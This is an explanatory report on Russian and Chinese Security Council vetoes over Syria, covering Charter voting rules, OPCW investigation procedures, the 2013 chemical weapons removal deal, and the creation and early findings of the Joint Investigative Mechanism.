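# Russian and Chinese Vetoes on Syria and the End of the Chemical Weapons Joint Investigative Mechanism

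## How a Security Council veto works, and who could investigate chemical weapons in Syria

The Syrian civil war grew out of protests against President Bashar al-Assad in 2011, and his government fell in December 2024. For most of the years between, the United Nations Security Council, which has the main responsibility within the UN for peace and security, could not agree on what to do about the war. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counts 18 Russian vetoes of drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them joined by China. In October and November 2017, Russia vetoed extensions of the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which the UN ran with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and the JIM closed. People who propose shared international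 oversight of AI now face the same design problem, since a rival power might be able to close a monitoring body in much the same way.

Assad's government fought the war alongside allied militias, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. Its opponents were a changing collection of armed groups, some of them Islamist, that received support at various times from the United States, Turkey and Gulf states. The Islamic State (ISIL) fought nearly everyone, and a US-backed, Kurdish-led force in the north-east fought mainly ISIL. Russia was Assad's strongest ally. It had sold weapons to Syria since Soviet times, kept a naval facility at Tartus on the Syrian coast, and began airstrikes on Assad's opponents in September 2015. China had no comparable military stake, but it maintained diplomatic and trade relations with Assad's government and objected on principle to outside powers pushing a government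 out of office. Security Council Report notes that China often abstains when Russia vetoes a draft resolution.

### Voting in the Council

The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, which includes every UN member, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each Council member one vote. According to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, a decision on a procedural matter takes nine votes in favour from any members. A decision on anything else takes nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which in practice means that a "no" from any of the five, known as a veto, defeats a draft even if the other fourteen support it. A draft can also fail without a veto if fewer than nine members vote for it, for example if eight vote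 yes and seven abstain.

The five permanent members have a veto because the UN would not have been created without it. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, had let any member of its Council block action, which led to gridlock. The powers that drafted the Charter in 1945 kept the right to block but limited it to themselves. At the San Francisco conference, smaller states objected that this violated the equality of sovereign states. According to Security Council Report, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home having defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his own copy. The great powers argued that nobody could expect them to take on duties for world peace under decisions they had opposed. This argument had some force, because the Council can order measures in which their own armed forces might have to take part. The veto is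 practically permanent, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members.

By one study's count, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments from the UN's founding to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of these, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. The total also includes two vetoes from private meetings that are not in the country counts. Since 1970 the United States has used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Between 2015 and 2024, vetoes were unusually concentrated on the Syrian war, which was the subject of 14 of the 37 drafts blocked.

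A permanent member can abstain to show its dislike of a text and still allow it through, because an abstention does not count as a veto, although the words "concurring votes" could suggest that all five must vote yes. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces how practice settled the point. In April 1946 a draft about Spain passed after the Soviet representative abstained, remarking that a negative vote from him would have blocked it. When Britain abstained on Indonesia the following year, the Council's president, Syria's representative, declared it accepted law that an abstention is not a veto, and nobody contradicted him. The International Court of Justice confirmed the practice in 1971. Two years later the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East conference with no permanent member voting yes. In January 2020 a resolution on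 aid to Syria passed with France as the only permanent member in favour, while the other four abstained for differing reasons.

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, a limit on the veto that governments seldom mention. Security Council Report lists reviving this duty among its options for curbing the veto. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has also met to debate the matter whenever a permanent member casts a veto, but this does not change the veto power itself.

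The veto does not apply to procedural decisions. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), when it was unclear whether a matter was procedural, the Council used to vote on that "preliminary question" first. The great powers had claimed a veto over this vote too, so a permanent member could block a matter from being treated as procedural and then veto the matter itself. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended treating a broad list of matters as procedural, including the creation of subsidiary bodies that the Council needs for its work. Had the Council fully followed this advice, nine members might now be able to create an investigation over a permanent member's objection. The Council has come to accept a narrower set of matters as procedural, such as adopting an agenda, suspending a meeting, inviting a speaker or calling an emergency session of the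 Assembly. In 2017 it treated the drafts on the JIM as substantive, so the veto applied.

Procedural decisions cannot be vetoed, but they still need nine votes in favor, so the procedural rule does not always help those who want more scrutiny. The list in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) includes two Syrian cases. In 2018 Russia and China objected to a briefing on Syria by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the proposal to hold it got eight votes, one too few. He spoke instead at an informal meeting that the members hurriedly arranged. In 2020 Russia wanted José Bustani, a former head of the OPCW, to speak at a meeting on chemical weapons in Syria, but only three members voted to hear him.

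### Mandates that run out

When the Council creates an investigative body or permits an operation, it gives it a mandate, usually with an end date. The legal scholar Galbraith (2021) found that Council resolutions almost always either set an end date or are open-ended. A permanent member can use its veto to block the renewal of a mandate that has an end date, or to stop the Council from ending an open-ended one.

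When the Council creates a body for one year, the resolution needs nine votes and no negative vote from a permanent member. Renewing the body takes a new resolution that must meet the same requirements. A permanent member that wants the body closed can therefore veto the renewal and let the mandate lapse, even if every other Council member votes to renew it. If the original resolution had set no end date, closing the body would take a new resolution with nine votes, and any permanent member could veto it.

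The body's supporters probably accept an end date because a doubtful permanent member is more likely to allow a temporary body than an open-ended one. Galbraith argues that clauses on how a resolution ends influence the bargaining over its creation. She makes the argument about a rarer device, which ends a resolution when a specified event occurs, but it seems to hold for dates as well. If members still disagree as the end date approaches, they sometimes agree on a technical rollover, a short renewal with little or no change to the terms, to allow more time for talks. A rollover also needs a vote, and a permanent member can veto it.

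The Council has at least once reversed the default. Its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal lifted earlier UN sanctions, but if a participant in the deal complained of a serious failure to comply, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would bring the sanctions back, so no permanent member could use its veto to shield Iran from them.

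The effect of a lapsed mandate depends on the investigating body's job, and people easily confuse the different jobs in chemical weapons cases. One is to establish that a breach occurred, for instance that a town's residents breathed sarin and that it came from a weapon. Attribution, or finding who was responsible, is a separate task that relies on evidence such as flight records, munition parts and the chemistry of the agent. After the investigators report, governments make the political decision whether to punish the culprit through sanctions or referral to a court. Whether to keep the investigating body in existence is another decision, which may come up before its work is finished. A veto on sanctions leaves the findings available for anyone to use, but a veto on renewal stops the body from producing more.

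### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its organisation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013. The OPCW, based in The Hague, oversees the treaty, and its voting rules differ from the Security Council's in nearly every way relevant here.

Under Article VIII of the Convention, all parties sit in a Conference, where each has one vote and none has a veto. They are to decide matters of substance by consensus where possible. If consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to bring the sides together. After that, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting is enough, and abstentions don't count. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the treaty's negotiators allowed majority votes because they foresaw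 differences that talks could not resolve.

Between sessions, an Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work. Members serve two-year terms and seats rotate by region, so the great powers have no guaranteed seats. The OPCW's *Executive Council* lists China, France, Britain and the United States as members for 2024–25, but not Russia. Decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two thirds of all 41 members, or 28, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote. It therefore takes 14 states to block such a decision, and no single government can do so alone.

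The treaty also has a procedure under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Under Article IX, any party may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right of refusal. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. By contrast, a single permanent member can veto a Security Council renewal. No government demanded a challenge inspection during the Syrian war, so nobody knows how the procedure would have worked there.

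The OPCW has limited power to punish violations. It can call on a state to correct the situation and recommend measures to its members. In particularly grave and urgent cases, Article VIII directs its Executive Council to take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Binding sanctions on a state that used chemical weapons would have to come from the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto them.

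### Who could look into an alleged attack

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) was the main investigator of the facts of chemical attacks in Syria. The organisation's Director-General announced it on 29 April 2014 after repeated reports of toxic chemicals in the fighting. According to the OPCW, its task is to determine whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons, and its mandate excludes identifying who did. Its experts interview casualties, witnesses and the doctors who treated the casualties, examine medical records and remnants of munitions, and collect samples, which they split between independent laboratories in different countries. By April 2024 the FFM had reported on 74 alleged incidents and concluded that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. It also investigated allegations from the Syrian government, including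 one about an October 2017 incident in Al-Yarmouk, where it found no reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used chemicals as a weapon.

The FFM operates under the Director-General's general authority to uphold the Convention, so no permanent member of the Security Council could end it by vetoing a renewal. The OPCW also cites decisions of its Executive Council, Security Council resolution 2118 of 2013 and Syria's own acceptance as support for the mission. OPCW staff agreed the mission's terms of reference with the Syrian authorities (OPCW, 2024). But the mission depended on the cooperation of the Syrian government, which was itself under suspicion.

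The FFM's narrow remit was deliberate and has a parallel in the Convention. A fact sheet by the International Peace Institute (2017) describes OPCW investigations as inquiries into whether a violation of the Convention occurred. The inspectors do not gather the further evidence that a war crimes prosecutor would need. The Convention's rules for formal inquiries, in *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, give inspectors access to affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps, and require a final report within 30 days of their return. The report must include anything they find that might help to identify where a weapon came from, such as impurities in a sample. The questions of what happened and who did it therefore overlap more than the FFM's mandate suggests, because evidence of how an agent was made can help to identify its maker.

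The UN Secretary-General can also investigate without a Council vote, so a permanent member cannot veto the inquiry. In 1987 the General Assembly asked him to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use from any member state, and the Security Council endorsed the arrangement the next year. There is no standing team, according to *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and the Secretary-General draws on it when a case arises. He used the power for Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and then, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*, for Syria in March 2013. The Syria mission, which finished its work in December 2013, was also limited to establishing whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had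 used them.

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged chemical attacks only in countries that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In countries that have joined, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has been responsible since 1997. Once Syria joined, new allegations therefore went to the OPCW, and from 2014 to its fact-finding mission, which had no mandate to identify the perpetrators. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) for a fixed term to do this. Al-Bab's *Chemical weapons in Syria* quotes its task as "to identify, to the greatest extent feasible" those behind the attacks.

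## 2011 to 2016: the first vetoes, and the agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons

The table lists the 18 drafts on Syria that Russia vetoed between October 2011 and July 2023, ten of them together with China. The votes, shown as for, against and abstaining, come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025), which lists every veto since 1946 with the official meeting record. Wikipedia's *Vetoed United Nations Security Council resolutions on Syria* lists the UN document numbers and most of the sponsors for drafts up to 2019.

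| Date | Draft | What it would have done | Vote | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct 2011 | S/2011/612 | Condemn the crackdown on protesters | 9–2–4 | Russia, China |
| 4 Feb 2012 | S/2012/77 | Support the Arab League's peace plan | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 19 July 2012 | S/2012/538 | Extend the UN observer mission and threaten sanctions | 11–2–2 | Russia, China |
| 22 May 2014 | S/2014/348 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
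| 8 Oct 2016 | S/2016/846 | Stop air attacks on Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | S/2016/1026 | Start a seven-day truce in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | Russia, China |
| 28 Feb 2017 | S/2017/172 | Impose sanctions over chemical weapons | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 Apr 2017 | S/2017/315 | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack and demand cooperation with investigators | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 Oct 2017 | S/2017/884 | Renew the JIM | 11–2–2 | Russia |
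| 16 Nov 2017 | S/2017/962 | Renew the JIM | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 17 Nov 2017 | S/2017/970 | Renew the JIM for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 Apr 2018 | S/2018/321 | Create a new body to attribute chemical attacks | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 19 Sept 2019 | S/2019/756 | Start a ceasefire in Idlib | 12–2–1 | Russia, China |
| 20 Dec 2019 | S/2019/961 | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 7 July 2020 | S/2020/654 | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
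| 10 July 2020 | S/2020/667 | Renew cross-border aid | 13–2–0 | Russia, China |
| 8 July 2022 | S/2022/538 | Renew cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 11 July 2023 | S/2023/506 | Renew cross-border aid | 13–1–1 | Russia |

Press totals are often lower because reporters could count only the vetoes cast by the time they wrote. An article from the summer of 2017 would correctly give Russia eight vetoes, and one from that December would give it eleven. China's ten vetoes on Syria are nearly half of all the vetoes it has ever cast. It abstained on the other eight drafts that Russia blocked. Nine of the 18 drafts would have extended a mandate that was about to run out: an observer mission in 2012, the JIM three times in 2017, and cross-border aid five times from 2019.

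### Three vetoes in ten months

Syrian security forces answered the protests of 2011 with gunfire and mass arrests. On 3 August the Council condemned the violence in a presidential statement, which its president reads out on behalf of all members. Britain, France, Germany and Portugal wanted a resolution with sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Council Negotiations on Syria Resolution* (2011), their August draft would have frozen the assets of Assad and 22 other leading Syrians, banned 22 people from travelling and imposed an arms embargo. Russia circulated its own text, and the Europeans removed the sanctions from theirs.

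Under the version that came to a vote on 4 October, the Council would have condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations" and demanded that the authorities stop using force against civilians and release political prisoners. After 30 days it would have considered its options, "including measures under Article 41" of the Charter. Article 41 covers sanctions and other steps short of armed force, which falls under Article 42. The draft got nine votes in favour, the minimum needed to adopt a resolution.

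The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the dispute was between political approaches and had little to do with wording. His main example was Libya, where the Council had authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in March 2011. Russia and China had let that resolution pass by abstaining. NATO aircraft then bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces for months, and by October rebels had taken the capital. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011), Churkin complained that a demand for a ceasefire in Libya had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade, and he was alarmed at talk of Libya as a model for NATO. He also objected to the draft's accusatory tone and argued that Assad's fall could destabilise the region, but said, "We're not advocates of the Assad regime." China's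 ambassador, Li Baodong, cited sovereignty and non-interference, and thought sanctions might make matters worse.

The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Libya argument a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Syria than stand with its people. But South Africa, which had voted for the Libya resolution, abstained on Syria partly because of how that resolution had been used. Its ambassador said that governments had abused Council texts and gone far beyond their mandates, and he suspected that punitive measures against Syria were "a prelude to other actions". India also objected to threats of sanctions or regime change. The draft's sponsors replied that they had already made concessions on the substance. Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, said they had dropped sanctions, called on all sides to reject violence, and referred to Article 41 to make clear that any later steps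 would be non-military, but the opponents had found each change unacceptable.

Morocco, then the Arab member of the Council, brought the next draft, in support of a plan for Syria that the Arab League had adopted on 22 January 2012. As in October, the sponsors made concessions. A working version of 30 January, *DRAFT UNSCR*, included a bracketed passage calling on other states to copy the League's measures against Syria. The final text left it out. The Council would have demanded that Syria withdraw its forces from cities, free people detained arbitrarily and allow peaceful demonstrations. It would also have condemned "all violence, irrespective of where it comes from".

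*Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria* (Snow, 2012) reported that European diplomats told the Associated Press the worsening crackdown left them no choice but to call the vote on 4 February, although Russia wanted a delay. Syrian forces had been shelling the city of Homs. Thirteen members voted yes, including India and South Africa, which had abstained four months earlier. Russia and China voted no. Churkin called the text "unbalanced" because it offered nothing to end attacks by armed groups, and he accused influential states of advocating regime change. Li said the draft put "undue emphasis" on pressing the government while the Council was still seriously divided.

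The charge of imbalance was partly right. The draft demanded that all sides end the violence, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012), but the detailed obligations, such as pulling troops out of towns, fell on the government. The charge of regime change was more justified than the sponsors admitted. Portugal's ambassador told the Council that the draft was not about regime change, yet it would have "fully" supported a plan for Assad to hand power to a deputy, as Emirates 24/7, a news site in Dubai, reported. Endorsing that plan would not have removed Assad, but it would have put the Council behind the idea that he should go, which Russia would not accept.

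In April 2012 the Council, including Russia and China, voted unanimously to send up to 300 unarmed observers to Syria for three months. They were to monitor a ceasefire under a six-point plan by Kofi Annan, the former Secretary-General. The ceasefire collapsed, and in mid-June the observers suspended their work because it had become too dangerous. On 19 July, the day before their mandate was due to end, the Council voted on a draft resolution that Britain, France, Germany, Portugal and the United States had proposed eight days earlier. It would have extended the mission by 45 days and given the government ten days to pull its heavy weapons back from towns or face the threat of sanctions.

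The usual positions on renewal were reversed in this vote. Russia, China, Pakistan and South Africa all wanted to extend the mandate, and several of them proposed a technical rollover. The mission could not operate, and the Western members would not renew it without some added pressure. Lyall Grant called a plain extension an "empty process", and Rice argued that unarmed observers could deter violence only if their reports had consequences. Russia and China vetoed the Western draft. The next day the Council unanimously gave the mission a final 30 days, and it left in August. Five years later Russia vetoed a 30-day rollover for the JIM.

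At the July 2012 meeting, Churkin complained that the sponsors had known their draft could not pass. The French ambassador, Gérard Araud, agreed, but said they had gone ahead because they "could not be accomplices to false diplomatic action" (United Nations press release, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria*, 2012). Brazil had made a milder complaint in October 2011, when it wished the sponsors had taken more time to win support. Russia was also writing drafts. It called consultations on one in December 2011 and withheld another from a vote in July 2012 (Security Council Report, 2012).

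### Did the drafts threaten force?

When the Council permits war, it usually authorises states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". None of these drafts did so. The October 2011 draft mentioned only Article 41 of the Charter. The February 2012 draft went further in ruling out force, since, as Azerbaijan's ambassador noted, nothing in it authorised measures under Article 42, which covers military action. The July draft invoked Chapter VII, which contains both articles, and Russia objected that the sponsors had failed to rule out intervention. But the draft threatened only sanctions, which Portugal said would not have been automatic, and Guatemala's ambassador pointed out that Article 41 excludes armed force.

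The stronger version of the Russian argument is that even a mild resolution on Syria was dangerous because it would be the first of a series. In February 2011 the Council had imposed sanctions on Libya and referred it to the International Criminal Court, with no mention of force. Less than three weeks later it authorised the air campaign. Each further step on Syria would have needed a new resolution, which Russia could veto. That safeguard was strong but not complete. Russia had reason to remember that in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new authorisation, claiming that earlier Council resolutions had already supplied one.

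The February 2012 draft is the best test of how much the fear of force mattered, because it contained no sanctions or deadline and stated that it did not authorize force under Article 42. Russia and China vetoed it anyway, although Libya's new government was among its sponsors. Worry about another Libya was probably sincere, and other governments shared it, but it can't explain that vote. The text still put pressure on Assad to give up power, which was all that was left for Russia to oppose, and Churkin opposed it openly.

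### The International Criminal Court and Aleppo

UN peace talks in Geneva broke down in February 2014, and by May the mediator, Lakhdar Brahimi, had announced his resignation. France then proposed that the Council refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Syria had never ratified the Court's statute, so the prosecutor could not act on crimes there by Syrians without a referral from the Council. The referral would have covered crimes committed since March 2011 by the government, its militias and the armed groups fighting them.

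More than 60 states sponsored the draft and 13 Council members voted for it. Churkin again cited Libya, where he said the 2011 referral had only inflamed the conflict. China argued that the Court should respect state sovereignty and that a referral would harm the chances of a settlement. No negotiations were under way, which weakened that last point. The complaint about one-sided texts did not fit this draft, which would have exposed rebel commanders to prosecution as much as Assad's generals. But a referral was worse for Assad than condemnation, because the Court recognises no immunity for heads of state and a case, once opened, would not need further Council votes.

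The two Aleppo drafts came after Russia had entered the war. Government forces and their allies had surrounded the rebel-held east of the city, and Russian and Syrian aircraft were bombing it. A ceasefire that the United States and Russia had negotiated in September 2016 lasted about a week. On 8 October France and Spain put a draft to the vote that demanded an end to all bombing of Aleppo and all military flights over it. Russia, which had been protecting an ally in 2011, was now voting on whether its own air force should stop, and in practice no rule prevented it from voting.

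Churkin argued that a halt to flights would shelter the fighters of Jabhat al-Nusra, the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda, who were in the city alongside other rebel groups. He offered a Russian text that called for separating these fighters from the other rebels but did not ban flights. It received four votes in favor and nine against. China abstained on the French draft and voted for the Russian one. Supporters of the French text answered that the jihadists were a small minority in a besieged area with perhaps a quarter of a million civilians, and that bombing did not distinguish between them and the civilians.

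On 5 December 2016, as government forces were capturing eastern Aleppo, Egypt, New Zealand and Spain proposed a seven-day truce to let aid in. Russia vetoed the draft resolution, and this time China did too. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, objected that rebels had used earlier pauses to rearm and that Russia and the United States were close to a deal on evacuating fighters. The American delegate denied that a deal was close. China said that members should have kept looking for consensus. On 19 December, after the fighting had ended, all 15 members voted to send UN staff to monitor the evacuation. The government controlled the whole city before the end of the month.

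### The agreement of September 2013

The agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons was an exception to this record. In July 2012 Syria's ambassador told the Council there was no basis for media reports that Syria intended to use chemical weapons, while Rice warned about the country's large stockpiles. A few days later the Syrian foreign ministry acknowledged having such weapons and promised never to use them on Syrians. In August President Barack Obama said their use would cross a "red line".

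Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. Estimates of the death toll ranged from a French minimum of 281 to the American government's figure of 1,429. The Secretary-General's investigators, who were already in Damascus to look into earlier allegations, reported on 16 September that they had found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin in surface-to-surface rockets. As their mandate required, they did not say who had fired them.

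The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government. Russia and Syria said the rebels had gassed their own side to draw in American forces. Human Rights Watch used flight directions from the UN report to trace the rockets to a Republican Guard base. The weapons analysts Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol replied that the larger rockets flew only about two kilometres, not far enough to have come from that base. This weakened the case for that launch site but did not clear the government, which had forces closer to where the rockets landed. In 2014 the UN's human rights commission of inquiry on Syria concluded that the perpetrators probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

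Obama prepared airstrikes. After Britain's parliament voted against taking part, he decided to ask Congress for approval, though the outcome there was doubtful. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, answering a reporter in London, said that Assad could avoid a strike by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not do it. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly took up the idea and Syria welcomed it. Kerry and Lavrov negotiated in Geneva and announced a framework on 14 September. On the same day Syria submitted its documents to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect for it a month later.

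The framework gave Syria a week to submit a full list of its chemical weapons and set a target of eliminating everything by mid-2014. The Convention ordinarily allows a state up to ten years. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the timetable, and a few hours later the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2118. The resolution bound Syria to cooperate and prohibited any party in the country from using, making or acquiring chemical weapons. It also called for those responsible for their use to face justice, but did not name anyone.

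Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mainly ingredients for sarin and other nerve agents, along with mustard agent. By the end of October 2013 it had disabled its declared production equipment under inspection. Moving the chemicals through a war took longer, and Syria missed several deadlines. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the stock from the port of Latakia between January and June 2014, with Russian and Chinese warships among their escorts. Crews on an American vessel, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised some 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea that summer. Commercial plants and government facilities in several countries destroyed the rest, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that none of the declared stock remained. Inspectors were already asking in 2014 whether Syria had declared everything.

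One explanation for why the Council agreed on this and on so little else is the threat of American strikes, which gave Russia and Syria something to lose if they refused. Assad said in a television interview that month that American threats had played no part and that he was giving up the weapons because Russia had asked him to. That is hard to believe, since his government had shown no willingness to join the Convention until that September. But by then it was doubtful that the United States would carry out its threat, and the threat doesn't explain why Russia offered a plan instead of waiting for Congress to reject the strikes. Russia also wanted to keep nerve agents out of the hands of jihadists, and the deal made it the equal partner of the United States in settling the crisis. The plan left Assad in office, and for most of a year it made his government indispensable, because nobody else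 could hand over the weapons.

Enforcement was the hardest part of the negotiation. The United States, Britain and France wanted a resolution under Chapter VII that would allow the Council to punish a breach. Russia refused and insisted that any violation would first have to be proved. As a compromise, the Council decided in paragraph 21 "to impose measures under Chapter VII" in the event of non-compliance or any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria. But the paragraph specifies no measures and no procedure for choosing them, so sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

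The July 2012 draft had also threatened Syria with measures that would need a further decision, and Russia had vetoed it. In 2013, by contrast, the threat applied to rebels as well as the government, and it came with a plan Russia had helped to write. Russia and China vetoed the first draft that tried to carry out the promise in paragraph 21, the sanctions text of February 2017.

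## 2015 to 2016: the Joint Investigative Mechanism is created and names its first perpetrators

Removing Syria's declared stock under resolution 2118 did not end the chemical attacks, because the attackers could use chlorine. States may keep chlorine for industrial uses such as purifying water and making paper, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a weapon. In September 2014 the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) concluded with a high degree of confidence that chlorine had been used repeatedly in three places in northern Syria: Talmenes, Al-Tamanah and Kafr Zita. The Council condemned such attacks in resolution 2209 on 6 March 2015. Ten days later, new attacks were reported in Sarmin and Qmenas, in Idlib province. In April a doctor from Sarmin told Council members at a closed meeting how he had failed to revive three siblings, the eldest aged three.

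The FFM's mandate did not allow it to identify perpetrators. On 7 August 2015 all 15 members of the Council, including Russia and China, voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), which created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" involved. At the UN Security Council's *7501st meeting* (2015), where the vote took place, Russia's representative, Churkin, said that the question of who had used chlorine remained open partly because no existing body had the mandate to answer it. He said that politicians had filled this gap with propaganda and that it had to be closed. He called the decision mainly preventive and said he expected the JIM to develop good working relations with Damascus.

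Some other members already had a culprit in mind. France's delegate noted that witnesses kept describing helicopters, which only the government had. Venezuela's delegate blamed foreign-financed terrorists. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, denied that the army had ever used chemical weapons and dismissed the helicopter testimony as fabrications collected in Turkey. Nigeria's representative said her country had no preconceptions about who was responsible. Governments that sincerely blamed the rebels had as much reason to vote for an investigation as those that blamed Assad.

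The resolution also contained limits that meant Russia risked little by voting yes, though Churkin did not give them as reasons. The JIM could take up only incidents in which the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used. *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, points out that this excluded the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, which the Secretary-General's own team had investigated. The JIM was to last one year, and the Council had to approve its terms of reference. As in 2013, the resolution promised measures under Chapter VII without naming any, so punishing Assad's government would still take another vote.

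### A small body with no power to compel

The Secretary-General drew up the terms of reference with the OPCW's Director-General, and the Council approved them on 10 September 2015 after a request for clarification. The mandate began on 24 September, when the JIM's leadership was complete. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed a three-member panel, with Adrian Neritani of Albania responsible for the political side and Eberhard Schanze of Germany for the investigation. The investigators worked in The Hague, near the OPCW, and the political and support staff worked in New York. One political officer kept contact with the government in Damascus. At full strength the JIM had 22 professional staff from 16 countries. It began full operations on 13 November, seven weeks into its one-year mandate.

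Resolution 2235 obliged the Syrian government and every other party in Syria to give the JIM access to any places, people and materials it reasonably considered relevant. In practice, the JIM could not force anyone to hand over a document or answer a question. It asked 28 governments for information, and 14 supplied material on particular cases. Its investigators interviewed only people who agreed to talk, and those people were not paid. The fighting kept investigators away from all the attack sites, so they could not take their own samples or look for new witnesses there. The JIM had no judicial authority and could not determine criminal liability.

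The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016) describes two phases for each case. In the first, staff sorted the FFM's material, which mentioned 116 alleged incidents. The OPCW had investigated 29, and 23 of these fell within the JIM's mandate. Staff scored the 23 on severity, the type of weapon and delivery, the quantity of data and the amount of forensically verified information, with equal weight for each. This produced the nine cases that the panel took up. The method favored attacks that had left good evidence, so the nine were not a representative sample of chemical attacks in Syria.

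In the second phase, which began in March 2016, staff investigated each case. They tried to establish the time, weather, place of impact, munition, means of delivery, damage and medical effects, and checked whether apparently separate accounts came from the same original source. Four outside forensic and defence institutes examined videos, photographs and craters. However, the JIM accepted the FFM's evidence "as is", without reassessing the reliability of its sources or methods, so any FFM error in finding that an attack had taken place could carry over into the JIM's work.

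### What counted as enough evidence

The JIM's panel had no earlier body's rules to borrow for identifying users of chemical weapons, so it wrote its own and published them in February 2016, six months before it named anyone. The highest level of evidence, "overwhelming evidence", meant highly convincing evidence to support a finding. "Substantial evidence" meant very solid evidence. "Sufficient evidence", the lowest level at which the panel would name a party, meant credible and reliable evidence that the party was involved. Below that level, the panel would report that the evidence was insufficient.

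These definitions left much to judgment. They gave no probabilities, and "sufficient" meant little more than that the panel found the evidence good enough. In all four cases in which it eventually named a party, the panel wrote that it had "sufficient information" to do so, the wording of its lowest level. A government that disliked a finding could accept that the JIM had followed its rules and still say that the bar was too low. *Chemical and biological security threats*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, identifies the basic difficulty in Syria as writing an attribution that governments could not go on disputing indefinitely, which was harder than proving that someone had used chemical weapons.

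### The nine cases

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism gave its first findings in its *Third report* (24 August 2016) and updated three of the nine cases in its *Fourth report* (21 October 2016). Eight cases concerned chlorine, and the ninth, Marea, concerned sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs.

| Place | Date of attack | Finding in August 2016 | Finding in October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
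| Kafr Zita | 11 April 2014 | Insufficient information | No change |
| Kafr Zita | 18 April 2014 | Close to sufficient | No change |
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Syrian armed forces | No change |
| Al-Tamanah | 29–30 April 2014 | Insufficient information | No change |
| Al-Tamanah | 25–26 May 2014 | Insufficient information | No change |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Close to sufficient | Syrian armed forces |
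| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Syrian armed forces | No change |
| Binnish | 24 March 2015 | Close to sufficient | No change |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | ISIL | No change |

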